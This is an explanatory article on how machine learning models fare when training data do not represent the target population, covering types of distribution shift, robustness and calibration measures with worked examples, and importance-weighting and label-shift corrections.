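# How well machine learning models hold up when training data do not represent the population they are used on

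## What it means for training data to be unrepresentative

A predictive model is a rule that uses what is known about a case to estimate something unknown. For instance, it might use a patient's age, blood pressure and test results to estimate the chance of a stroke. In machine learning, an algorithm picks the rule from a large family of candidates by finding the one with the lowest average error on example records, such as those of past patients. Textbooks call this empirical risk minimization, but a plainer name is "ordinary training". The process that produced the records is the source distribution. The target population is the people, places or period on which the rule will later be used.

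Ordinary training assumes that the training data come from the same distribution as the target population, but often they do not. Healthy and health-conscious people volunteer for studies more readily than others, and some patients drop out before their outcomes are recorded. Data have sampling bias when some members of the target population are systematically more likely than others to be included. Distribution shift is a broader term for any difference between the source distribution, which the training data come from, and the target population's distribution, including differences that arise because the world changed after the data were collected. *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 152 medical prediction studies. In 63 of them, the study population did not represent the target population or the published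 details were insufficient to tell.

Testing on held-out data, the usual safeguard, does not catch the problem. Before training, a developer sets aside a random part of the records as a test set, then measures the trained model's error on it. This guards against overfitting, where a model fits the quirks of its training examples and fails on new ones. But as Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) point out in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, a random split gives both parts the same origin, so the held-out error is only an average over the source distribution. If the model does badly on a kind of patient who is rare in the records but common in the target population, those errors barely affect the average. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, describe declines in performance after good test results as routine.

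Dockès and colleagues give the example of a 2017 contest to predict from a chest scan whether a person would be diagnosed with lung cancer within a year. The people in the dataset had to be smokers and free of recent problems such as pneumonia. A winning model could score very well on held-out scans from that dataset and still mistake some other lung disease for cancer in an ordinary hospital, because the held-out scans included no patients with that disease either. Testing on data that another team collected is a better check, but if severely ill patients are hard to recruit, they are probably missing from that data too.

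### Four kinds of mismatch

Write X for the inputs, Y for the outcome, and S for selection, with S = 1 for a person who enters the training data and S = 0 for one who does not. The selection indicator comes from Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, who brought into machine learning a problem that econometricians knew from surveys. P(X) is the mix of inputs in a population, and P(Y | X) is the chance of each outcome given the inputs. Together they fix the joint distribution, which factors in two ways:

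P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

Most of the vocabulary of the field comes from asking which of these factors changed.

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) stays the same. Amos Storkey gives the example of a public smoking ban in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009). After the ban, fewer people smoke heavily, but a person with given smoking habits has the same risk of lung cancer as before.

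Under label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that is more common at one hospital than at another but produces the same symptoms at both. By Bayes' rule, P(Y | X) also changes unless the inputs fully determine the outcome, so a patient with the same cough is more likely to have the disease at the hospital where it is more common.

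Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), whatever its cause. For example, a hospital might revise its treatment protocol, so that patients with the same features on admission fare better than before. By this definition, label shift is a special case of concept shift, but it has its own name because P(Y | X) then changes according to a known formula. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) describes a less visible cause, where two groups of patients may differ in something nobody recorded, such as a genetic alteration.

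The three shifts describe what differs between two distributions, while selection on the outcome describes how a difference arose. Under this kind of selection, whether a person enters the data depends on Y even among people with the same X. For example, a clinic's records cover people who sought care, so at every age they include a larger share of ill people than of well people.

Real cases rarely fit only one definition. Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022), in *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, cite a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, that was developed on patients already referred to specialist care. Among general practice patients, fewer of whom have a clot, the model detected a smaller share of the clots and correctly ruled out clots in a smaller share of the patients without one. Wan and colleagues classify this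 as label shift. However, strict label shift could not have lowered either share, because both depend only on what the inputs look like among patients with clots and among those without, which label shift does not change. The patients with clots must also have had different inputs, perhaps because they were seen earlier in the disease. Butler and colleagues hold that such joint shifts are more common in healthcare than pure ones.

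Terminology varies across this literature. Zadrozny uses "sample selection bias" mainly for selection that depends on the inputs alone, whereas Storkey reserves it for selection that depends on the outcome. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, define one form of "selection bias" exactly as others define covariate shift. Wan and colleagues call any change in P(X) covariate shift, even if P(Y | X) also changes.

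### How sampling bias can produce any of them

Bayes' rule links the relation in the sample to the relation in the population:

P(Y | X, S = 1) = P(Y | X) × P(S = 1 | X, Y) / P(S = 1 | X)

If selection depends only on the inputs, the top and bottom of the fraction at the end cancel. The sample then has the wrong mix of people but the right relation between inputs and outcome, which is called covariate shift. If selection depends only on the outcome, the sample has too many or too few ill people, but the ill people in it are typical of the ill. This is called label shift. If selection depends on both inputs and outcome, P(Y | X) can change in almost any way. Zadrozny concludes that in this case no one can learn the relation from the sample without data on some further variable that governs selection.

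*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a startup its writers had advised, which was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company could easily get samples from patients but not from healthy older men, so it asked university students to serve as the healthy group. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet and many other factors unrelated to the disease. The textbook calls this extreme covariate shift. The problem seems worse than that, because nearly every older man in the data would have been ill, and the relation between age and illness would itself have been a result of how the company recruited people.

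Selection can distort the relation between inputs and outcome even when nobody chooses people by their outcome. Dockès and colleagues simulate estimating a tumor's volume from a scan whose brightness depends on both the tumor and the dose of a contrast agent. If a hospital discards noisy images, it selects on the inputs, X, and the relation between image and tumor does not change. But if patients who received a low dose are less likely to enter the data, the remaining scans are brighter than usual for a tumor of a given size, and a model trained on them will underestimate tumors in patients at large. If the dose had been among the inputs, the same selection would have been harmless covariate shift. The type of mismatch therefore depends partly on which variables were recorded, so Zadrozny advises including as inputs all the variables that affect selection, even those with no direct bearing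 on the outcome.

Selection can also be mistaken for a change in how outcomes arise. Ulichney and Coston study "selective labels", outcomes recorded only for people whom an earlier decision picked out, such as patients a doctor sent for a test. The relation between inputs and outcome can differ between tested patients and all patients even if the disease has not changed. More generally, Butler and colleagues note that P(Y | X), the probability of an outcome given the inputs, can change because the mechanism changed, because an unrecorded common cause shifted, or because of selection. These causes look the same in the data but call for different remedies.

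### One population, two samples

In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, half are under 50 and have a 2% risk of a disease, and half are over 50 and have a 10% risk, so the mean risk is 6%. A model predicts each person's risk from age alone.

Under scheme A, people over 50 are four times as likely to enter the sample as people under 50 (for example, 40% versus 10%), perhaps because they visit clinics more. Under scheme B, ill people are four times as likely to enter as healthy people (again 40% versus 10%), and age has no direct effect.

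| | Town | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50: ill / all | 100 / 5,000 | 10 / 500 | 40 / 530 |
| Over 50: ill / all | 500 / 5,000 | 200 / 2,000 | 200 / 650 |
| Share over 50 | 50% | 80% | 55% |
| Risk under 50 | 2% | 2% | 7.5% |
| Risk over 50 | 10% | 10% | 30.8% |
| Mean risk | 6% | 8.4% | 20.3% |

Sample A gives the wrong mean risk, 8.4% instead of 6%, but the correct risk within each age group. Scheme A samples one in ten young people whether they are ill or well, so the proportion of the young who are ill is the same in the sample as in the town. The same is true of the old, because scheme A also samples the ill and the well among them at equal rates. Anyone who knows the town's true age mix can therefore recover the true mean by weighting each group's risk by its share of the population.

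In sample B the risks within the age groups are wrong as well. Scheme B multiplies the odds of illness by four in each group, from 2:98 to 8:98 among the young and from 10:90 to 40:90 among the old. This raises the risks from 2% to 7.5% and from 10% to 30.8%. The sample keeps the town's age profile among the ill (five in six are over 50) and among the well, so this is label shift. Using the true age mix does not correct the overall risk, since averaging 7.5% and 30.8% over two equal halves gives 19.2%, still more than three times the true figure. A held-out test would not reveal the error either, because a random tenth of sample B has the same inflated risks, apart from chance variation, and a model that predicts 7.5% and 30.8% would look excellent on it.

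### Why no guarantee is possible without an assumption

In a hypothetical second town, also half under 50 and half over, the true rates of disease are 7.5% among the young and 30.8% among the old. Its clinics select on age alone and take in older people at about 1.2 times the rate of younger ones. The expected sample from this town matches sample B in every cell. No algorithm can tell from the records which town they came from, yet the true mean risk is 6% in the first town and 19.2% in the second. More records of the same kind would only give more precise estimates of the same table.

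*Environment and Distribution Shift* describes an extreme case in which the inputs in the target population look exactly as they did in training, but every label is flipped, so that whatever was a cat is now a dog. Unlabeled data could never reveal this change. Some assumption must therefore link the training data to the target population, and it has to come from outside the data.

Covariate shift, the assumption that P(Y | X) is the same in the source and target populations, links the two, but *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proved that this assumption alone is too weak to guarantee success. The paper considered a learner with labeled data from the source and only unlabeled data from the target. Even under covariate shift, such a learner can fail if the inputs in the two populations are not similar, or if no single rule available to it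 does well on both. For example, training data with no patients over 80 do not show how outcomes depend on inputs for those patients, even if that relation is the same in both populations.

Ulichney and Coston give four conditions that are needed even to estimate a finished model's error in a new population when source outcomes are recorded selectively. First, among people with the same inputs, whether an outcome was recorded must be unrelated to the outcome itself. Second, P(Y | X) must be the same in source and target. Third, every kind of person must have had some chance of a recorded outcome. Fourth, the source must cover the target's range of inputs. The first two conditions matter most, but the observable data cannot directly test them, so an analyst can only argue for them from knowledge of how the records came about.

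### Simple and flexible models

Scheme A leaves the risk within each age group unchanged, so whether the covariate shift does harm depends on the model. The simplest possible model predicts a single number for everybody. Ordinary training with squared error sets that number to the sample mean, 8.4%, whereas the best single number for the town is 6%. A model with a separate number for each age group arrives at 2% and 10% from sample A, as it would from a random sample. The mix of ages in the sample affects only the first model's predictions, because that model has to fit young and old with the same number.

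Storkey's chapter in Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues illustrates the same point with a straight line fitted to points that lie on a curve. The line follows the curve where the training points are dense and misses it elsewhere, so a shift in the inputs moves the target cases to where the line is wrong. Statisticians call a model well-specified if some setting of its parameters matches the true relation, and misspecified otherwise. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) traces the formal result to Hidetoshi Shimodaira, who found in 2000 that ordinary maximum likelihood needs no correction for covariate shift when the model is well-specified, but can produce a model far from the best available one when it is misspecified. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) strengthened the well-specified result in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for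 Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. They proved that, for a broad class of well-specified models, no method beats ordinary maximum likelihood on the source data by more than a constant factor. They also argue that today's very large models are close to well-specified because they can express almost any relation, which is plausible but not part of the proof.

Experiments mostly agree with the theory. Zadrozny trained four kinds of classifier on a standard benchmark after making people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training data as older people. Logistic regression did worse with biased data than with unbiased data, but the gap shrank as the sample grew. The error of naive Bayes, which treats the inputs as independent of one another within each class, rose as the amount of biased data increased. Decision trees did well, although her analysis had suggested they would not. She concluded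 that logistic regression is immune to this sort of selection given enough data. That claim is too broad, because it assumes that the true relation has the logistic form.

Dockès and colleagues trained models to predict who smokes, using data from 90,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They varied the ages of the people in the training and test sets. A flexible method that combines many small decision trees beat a linear model whether or not the ages in the two sets differed, but both models did worse when trained on the wrong age group.

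One remaining problem with sample A is lower precision. It contains only 500 young people, ten of them ill, so the estimate of their 2% risk has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. A random sample of the same total size would have 1,250 young people and a standard error of 0.4 points. Flexibility does not help under scheme B, where the model with a separate number for each age group learns the wrong risks, 7.5% and 30.8%.

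### Where opinions divide

Researchers who accept all this still hold five different views about what to do. The first group would reweight the sample to match the population, giving each case an importance weight, which is how much more common its kind is in the target population than in the training data. A second would train for the worst population that seems plausible, a third would rely only on relations that hold everywhere, and a fourth would use larger and more varied training data. The fifth holds that no preparation suffices, so users must test and update the model wherever they use it. Much of the disagreement is about whether the mix of cases or the relation between inputs and outcome usually changes. It also depends on whether anyone can foresee a failure before outcomes are known, and whether a very large sample can make up for being unrepresentative. Epidemic forecasting is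 a difficult case for all five views because conditions change while the forecasters are still working.

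## How robustness is measured

To compare the five views, researchers need a measure of how well a model holds up, and the usual measures can rank two models differently. In the invented example below, two models diagnose a disease, and 80% of patients in the target population are under 65.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out source data | 80% | 90% |
| Target accuracy, under 65 | 71% | 85% |
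| Target accuracy, 65 and over | 66% | 55% |
| Target accuracy, all patients | 70% | 79% |
| Shift gap | 10 points | 11 points |
| Worst-group accuracy | 66% | 55% |
| Target accuracy of a typical model with the same source accuracy | 69% | 76% |
| Effective robustness | +1 point | +3 points |

Target accuracy, the share of correct predictions in the target population, is nine points higher for model B. A hospital would usually care about this figure most, but it is an average, so it doesn't show how badly B does with older patients. It also cannot show whether B loses little accuracy under the shift or was already the better model before it.

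The shift gap is source accuracy minus target accuracy. A small gap does not prove that a model is good, since a model that guesses at random does equally badly everywhere and has no gap. The gap also widens if the target cases are inherently harder, which is not the model's fault. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, reduced this problem by using test images whose labels people had carefully reviewed. They also cite evidence that people classify one of the new image sets about as well as the original. Medical data rarely allow such a check, because an outcome such as death within a year may be harder to predict in one population than in another, even for the best possible model.

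Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among a stated list of groups, and A's is 11 points higher than B's. It does not measure accuracy in groups that nobody listed or recorded. It is also imprecise when the worst group is small. If the test included only 50 older patients, B's 55% accuracy in that group would have a standard error of seven points.

Taori and colleagues proposed effective robustness to separate robustness from general skill. Because target accuracy tends to rise with source accuracy, they fitted a line through the results of ordinary models and measured how far above or below it a given model falls:

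effective robustness = target accuracy − β(source accuracy)

Here β(x) is the target accuracy that the line predicts for a model with source accuracy x. The line is straight on the log-odds scale, so logit β(x) = w × logit(x) + b, where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)) and w and b are the fitted slope and intercept. In the table, both models have higher target accuracy than the line predicts, and the gap is larger for B.

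A model can gain effective robustness while becoming less accurate on the target data. Taori and colleagues tested image classifiers on sets of nearly identical video frames, scoring each set by the model's worst prediction. Models trained to resist deliberately altered images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. However, among models of one common design, this training lowered accuracy on the same test by an average of 8.5 points. Taori and colleagues therefore report relative robustness as well, which is the change in target accuracy caused by an intervention. They call an intervention useful only if effective and relative robustness are both positive.

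The result also depends on which source test set defines the line. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. Whichever collection they used to measure source accuracy, the models trained on the other one generally looked more robust. A model scores lower on a source test that does not match its training data, which lowers the target accuracy expected of it and makes its actual result look better. They propose predicting target accuracy from both source accuracies at once. In a similar comparison on small images, this cut the apparent advantage of ImageNet models on one target test from 3.9 points to 0.6. Comparing models from two hospitals using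 only one hospital's held-out records would introduce the same bias.

The term "effective robustness" has no settled meaning. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses it for target accuracy divided by source accuracy. Models A and B almost tie on this measure, at 87.5% and 87.8%.

### Comparing a model with a naive baseline and with itself

*CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) uses two reference points to score models that predict the paths of road users. It divides about 45,000 driving scenes in three ways, each time withholding one kind from training: scenes crowded with irrelevant road users, scenes with a high risk of accidents, or scenes with unusual road layouts. A fourth, random division serves as the case without a shift.

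The first score, quality, is the error of a naive model divided by the error of the model being tested. The naive model uses only the car's own past path, without the map or other traffic. The second score, stability, is the tested model's error after training on the random division, divided by its error after training on one of the shifted divisions. For both ratios, higher is better, and 1 means the two errors are equal. Navarro and colleagues calculate each ratio separately for scenes like those in training and for the withheld scenes, then take the geometric mean of the two results (the square root of their product). They average these means over five measures of error and the three shifted divisions.

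The two scores ranked the models in nearly opposite orders. Wayformer had the highest quality, about 2.8, while the naive model, whose quality is 1 by definition, had the highest stability, about 1.03. AutoBot came second on quality and last on stability, so someone choosing by stability alone would have rejected it. Yet under all three shifts, its predicted paths came too close to other road users less often than any other model's.

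The naive model's first place on stability is doubtful, however, because it depends on the division by road layout. On the other two shifts alone, the model would have ranked fourth of five. Under the road-layout division, its average error in final position was about 8 meters on both familiar and withheld scenes, compared with more than 10 meters under the random division. Easier scenes probably don't explain the difference, because both divisions use the same 45,000 scenes. The training run may have gone better, and Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per division.

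Results from different papers are even harder to compare, because most researchers choose their own shifts. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) surveyed papers on probes, small classifiers that estimate how much to trust a language model's answer. No two papers used the same combination of shifted datasets, and 54% tested only one type of shift.

### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

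A risk model can rank patients correctly while getting their probabilities wrong. AUROC measures only the ranking. It is the probability that the model gives a random patient with the outcome a higher risk than a random patient without it, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, and three numbers commonly summarize it.

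The observed-to-expected ratio divides the number of outcomes by the sum of the predicted risks, so a ratio below 1 means the model predicted too many. The other two come from fitting the line

logit(observed risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk)

The calibration intercept is the value of a when b is fixed at 1. It should be 0, and a negative value means the predicted risks are too high overall. The calibration slope is b, which should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme (too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones). A slope above 1 means they are too close together.

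In the town of 10,000 people from the previous section, a model can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. A model trained on sample B, which has too many ill people, predicts risks of 7.5% for the young and 30.8% for the old instead of 2% and 10%. It predicts 1,916 cases where there are 600, an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.31. Its calibration intercept is −1.39, the logarithm of one quarter, because all its predicted odds are four times the true odds. Yet its calibration slope is 1, and its AUROC of 0.68 is the same as that of a model with the true risks, since both rank the old above the young. By contrast, a model that gave everyone the town's mean risk of 6% would have a perfect observed-to-expected ratio but an AUROC of 0.5.

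*Postoperative mortality risk assessment in colorectal cancer* tested a Dutch model on new patients and found a milder version of the same error. The model predicted an average risk of death of 2.2%, but 1.6% of the patients died. Lowering the intercept by 0.32, a simple form of recalibration, corrected the average, and the calibration slope was then 0.96.

The Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT) did much worse in New Zealand. British researchers had developed it to predict death within 30 days of surgery from six facts known beforehand, such as the patient's age and the urgency of the operation. In *National risk prediction model for perioperative mortality in non-cardiac surgery*, Campbell, Boyle and colleagues (2019) applied it to 360,140 patients. Its AUROC was high, at 0.906, but its calibration was so poor that they judged it invalid for the country's surgical population. The reported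 calibration slope was 5.32. If this is the usual slope on the log-odds scale, a threefold increase in the predicted odds of death corresponds to a more than 300-fold increase in the true odds. That is hard to believe, so Campbell and colleagues may have calculated the slope in another way.

Semenas, Helleberg and colleagues (2023), in *Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT) to predict 30-day postoperative mortality*, describe the New Zealand result as a large overestimation of risk. Of the New Zealand patients, 63% were in the healthiest of five grades of physical condition and 0.7% died, compared with 32% and 1.4% of the patients used to develop SORT. Semenas and colleagues doubt that the mix of patients was the only cause. When they tested SORT on 17,965 patients in Sweden, the AUROC was 0.91, almost the same as in New Zealand, but the slope was 1.04. The intercept was 0.42, a sign that SORT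 somewhat underestimated risk there. An AUROC of about 0.91 can therefore accompany either a large overestimate of risk or a slight underestimate.

AUROC can also fall even when the predicted risks are accurate. Among 1,807 high-risk patients in the Swedish data, it dropped to 0.79, but the calibration slope was 0.89 and the intercept was −0.04, neither clearly different from its ideal value. Patients who are all at high risk are harder to rank by risk, so a lower AUROC in a new hospital may reflect a narrower range of risk among its patients.

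Calibration is hard to judge from few outcomes. *Predicting the Unpredictable*, a 2026 study of surgery for gynecological cancers, compared several scores on a group of patients of whom seven died. An older score, POSSUM, predicted 45.5 deaths, which is clearly far too many. The study's own model predicted 5.8, but this is weak evidence of good calibration because seven deaths are compatible with any true expected number from about 3 to 14.

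### Scoring forecasts

Epidemic forecasters predict counts, such as next week's hospital admissions. The absolute error is the distance between the forecast and the actual count, and the relative error is that distance divided by the actual count. In *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) prefer absolute error. They argue that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should be penalized more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur, although the relative error is 50% in both cases.

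Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, point out a drawback of scoring forecasts by absolute error. Epidemics grow by multiplication, so if the true count is 400, forecasts of 200 and 800 are equally wrong about the growth rate, but their absolute errors are 200 and 400. Taking logarithms before scoring makes the two errors equal. They scored seven models' COVID-19 forecasts for 32 European locations both ways, and the models' average rankings changed considerably. The log scale penalized missing the start of a wave more heavily and missing the downturn after a peak less heavily, so the choice of scale affects which failures under changing conditions count as serious.

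Most forecasters also give intervals. Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside them, so 80% intervals should contain 80% of outcomes. A forecaster can reach high coverage by making the intervals very wide. Bracher and colleagues compared two influenza models whose 80% intervals covered 88% and 100% of outcomes in one season. The second model was further from the target but had the better overall score, because its intervals were about as wide on average as the first model's and it received smaller penalties for outcomes outside its intervals.

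That overall score was the weighted interval score, which *EpiFlow* (2026) calls the de facto standard in the field. It combines the width of the intervals with a penalty for missing, and lower is better. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the interval score is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance of the outcome outside the interval, or 0 if it is inside)

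With K intervals, a median forecast m and an outcome y, the weighted interval score is

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + the sum over all intervals of (α/2) × IS] / (K + ½)

Suppose a forecast for weekly admissions has a median of 100, a 50% interval from 80 to 130 and a 90% interval from 60 to 180, and that 150 people are admitted.

- The median misses by 50, which contributes ½ × 50 = 25.
- The 50% interval (α = 0.5) is 50 wide and misses by 20, so its score is 50 + 4 × 20 = 130, which contributes 0.25 × 130 = 32.5.
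- The 90% interval (α = 0.1) is 120 wide and contains the outcome, which contributes 0.05 × 120 = 6.

The total is 63.5, and dividing by 2.5 gives a score of 25.4. A more confident forecast with the same median, a 50% interval from 95 to 105 and a 90% interval from 90 to 110 would have scored 45.4. If exactly 100 people had been admitted, the confident forecast would have had the better score, 1.4 compared with 7.4.

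The weighted interval score is proper, meaning that forecasters cannot expect to improve it by reporting anything other than what they believe. The older logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, is also proper, but the two can rank forecasts differently when the outcome is far from all of them. Bracher and colleagues give an example in which 190 hospital beds were needed and two forecasts both fell well short. The more spread-out forecast gets the better logarithmic score because it gave 190 a slightly higher probability, but the forecast centered on a higher number gets the better weighted interval score and would have led a hospital to prepare more beds. The choice of score matters most when conditions have changed, because such large misses are most likely then.

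Because the weighted interval score grows with the counts, scores from different places or periods are not directly comparable. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* found lower scores for regions than for whole countries, mainly because regional counts are smaller. Forecasters therefore often measure skill by dividing a model's score by that of a naive baseline. In *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, the simplest baseline predicted the same number as in the past week. Suppose last week's admissions in the worked example were 90. A baseline that predicted only that number would score 60, its absolute error, and the first forecast's ratio would be 25.4 / 60, or 0.42. This ratio overstates the forecast's skill, since a baseline with sensible intervals would have scored lower than 60.

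Bosse and colleagues instead compare every pair of models on the forecasts both made, then take the geometric mean of each model's score ratios. This method can be used when some forecasts are missing, but a model's result then depends on which other models are included. All these measures also score forecasts against the recorded count as if it were correct, even when surveillance misses many infections.

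### Tests of biomedical foundation models

Foundation models, which developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks, are harder to test because their uses are so varied. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 50 such models in medicine and biology. About 31% came with no robustness test. The most common evidence of robustness, reported for 33%, was consistent performance on several datasets. Xian and colleagues consider this weak because the relationship between the datasets is usually unknown. Only 9.8% of the models came with tests on data from external sites, and 5.9% with tests on shifted data.

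Xian and colleagues propose that developers write a robustness specification for each task, listing the conditions most likely to cause failures in use. Each test should pair a way the data can degrade with the performance measure that needs protecting. For an assistant that drafts reports on MRI scans, their list includes scanners from the four leading vendors, differences in contrast and cropping, and common imaging artifacts. For a pharmacy chatbot, it includes spelling mistakes, incomplete patient information and harmful drug interactions. They prefer these realistic changes to the common practice of altering the input by any amount up to a mathematical limit, which can produce cases that never occur.

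The article includes robustness to changes in patient groups and disease prevalence among the kinds to consider, but neither list mentions prevalence or differences in patients' ages, and neither sets a pass mark. An assistant could therefore meet its specification and still do much worse for older patients.

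## First view: reweight the sample to match the population

In 1952 the survey statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson showed that an unrepresentative sample can still give an unbiased estimate of a population total if each respondent is weighted in inverse proportion to their chance of selection. People who hold the first view apply this idea to training data. They estimate how much more likely some cases were to enter the data than others, then weight the cases to correct for the difference. This requires no new outcome data from the target population and no new kind of model. In a simple case, a census table of people's ages provides all the information needed about the target population.

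### Why weighting works

Let p(x) be the share of cases with inputs x in the source and q(x) their share in the target population. Let L(x, y) be a model's error on a case with inputs x and outcome y. Under covariate shift, P(y | x) is the same in both populations, so, summing over all x and y,

target error = Σ q(x) × P(y | x) × L(x, y)

= Σ p(x) × P(y | x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × L(x, y)

The second line multiplies and divides by p(x), which is valid if p(x) is above zero wherever q(x) is. The result is the average, over the source, of each error multiplied by its importance weight, q(x)/p(x). Minimizing the weighted error on source examples therefore trains a model for the target population, as Shimodaira proposed in 2000. The identity holds for any model and any measure of error, so weighted errors on held-out source data can also estimate how well a finished model will do in the target population.

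In the town of 10,000 people, scheme A drew 20% of its sample from people under 50, who are half the town, and 80% from people over 50. Each group's weight is its share of the town divided by its share of the sample, which is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the young and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the old. The 10 ill young people then count as 25 and the 200 ill old people as 125, which makes 150 in a sample of 2,500, or 6%. This is the town's true mean risk, whereas the unweighted sample gave 8.4%.

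Unequal weights usually cost precision, because a few heavily weighted people can sway the result. If the weights average 1, a standard formula for the effective sample size is

effective sample size = n / (1 + variance of the weights)

In scheme A the variance is 0.5625, so the formula gives an effective sample size of 1,600, or 64% of the 2,500 records. The formula is only a rule of thumb, since it assumes that outcomes vary equally at every weight. It underestimates the precision of the mean risk estimate in scheme A, because that scheme oversamples older people, whose outcomes vary more. The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 0.47 percentage points, no worse than a random sample of 2,500 would give.

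### Where the weights come from

The best case is a designed sample with known sampling rates. Scheme A took 10% of the young and 40% of the old, so each young person in the sample stands for 10 people in the town and each old person for 2.5. Dividing these numbers by their sample average, 4, gives the weights 2.5 and 0.625 again.

When nobody knows the rates, a classifier can estimate them. The analyst pools the source data with a sample of inputs from the target population and trains the classifier to tell which of the two each record came from. If P is the predicted probability that a record came from the source, its weight is proportional to (1 − P)/P. For example, if sample A is pooled with a random 2,500 people from the town, 500 of the young people come from the source and 1,250 from the target, so a young person has a P of 0.286 and a weight of 2.5. Schoeler, Speed and colleagues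 used this method with hundreds of predictors in *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* (2023). The method requires the classifier's probabilities to be accurate, which they may not be even if it sorts the records well.

Kernel mean matching skips the probabilities. It looks for weights that make the weighted source sample resemble the target sample by minimizing

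‖ (1/n) × Σ wᵢ φ(xᵢ) − (1/m) × Σ φ(x′ⱼ) ‖²

Here the xᵢ are the n source inputs, the x′ⱼ are the m target inputs, and φ turns each input into a long list of features. The weights must also stay within set limits and average about 1. If φ recorded only the age group, the weights would again be 2.5 and 0.625. With richer features, the method matches averages, spreads and combinations of inputs at once, but its computing time grows with the cube of the sample size. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, could not run a version of it on more than about 8,000 images. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007), in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, argued for estimating the ratio q(x)/p(x) directly, because estimating each density separately and then dividing is harder.

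Any of these methods can improve the overall match and still leave some inputs out of balance, including ones that matter later. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) separates building a correction from knowing that it is safe to use, and offers a statistical test of whether given weights balance the inputs. Even perfect balance does not prove that the answer is correct, as scheme B shows.

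### When selection depends on the outcome

Scheme B sampled 40% of ill people and 10% of healthy people, so weighting its sample by age still gives a mean risk of 19.2% instead of the population's 6%. The weights hardly vary (1.11 for the young and 0.91 for the old) and the effective sample size is about 99% of the actual sample size, so the usual diagnostics would not reveal the error.

Weighting could still work here, since weights of 2.5 for each ill person and 10 for each healthy one would recover 6%. But choosing those weights requires knowing either the sampling rates or the frequency of illness in the town, and that frequency is often what the analyst wants to find out. Lipton and colleagues give a way to estimate it, assuming label shift. They imagine a model trained in August to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5% of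 patients. The true rate is probably not 5%, because the model makes mistakes and was trained when very few patients were ill, but an analyst can use labeled source data to measure the pattern of its mistakes.

The pattern is the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each prediction for each true outcome. Under label shift, the inputs seen with each outcome do not change, so neither do these rates. With two outcomes,

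share flagged in the target = s × r + f × (1 − r)

where s is the share of true cases that the model flags, f is the share of non-cases it flags, and r is the unknown frequency of the outcome in the target. Solving for r gives

r = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

Even a very crude model is enough. Suppose it flags everyone over 50. In sample B it flags 83.33% of the ill and 47.87% of the well, and in the town it flags 50% of people. The estimate is (50 − 47.87) / (83.33 − 47.87), which is 6%. The analyst has used the same information as before, sample B and the town's age mix, but gets the right answer instead of 19.2% by assuming label shift rather than covariate shift. In the second hypothetical town, where the true figure was 19.2%, assuming label shift would have given the wrong answer.

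Once the frequency is known, Bayes' rule corrects each prediction:

new odds = old odds × (target odds of the outcome / source odds of the outcome)

Suppose a model trained where 20% of patients had a disease moves to a hospital where 5% do. The odds of disease fall from 0.25 to 0.053, so the correction multiplies the odds of every prediction by 0.21. A prediction of 50%, or odds of 1, becomes 17.4%. In sample B the multiplier is one quarter, and the predicted risks of 7.5% and 30.8% return to 2% and 10%. Lipton and colleagues instead retrained their model, weighting each outcome by its frequency in the target divided by its frequency in the source.

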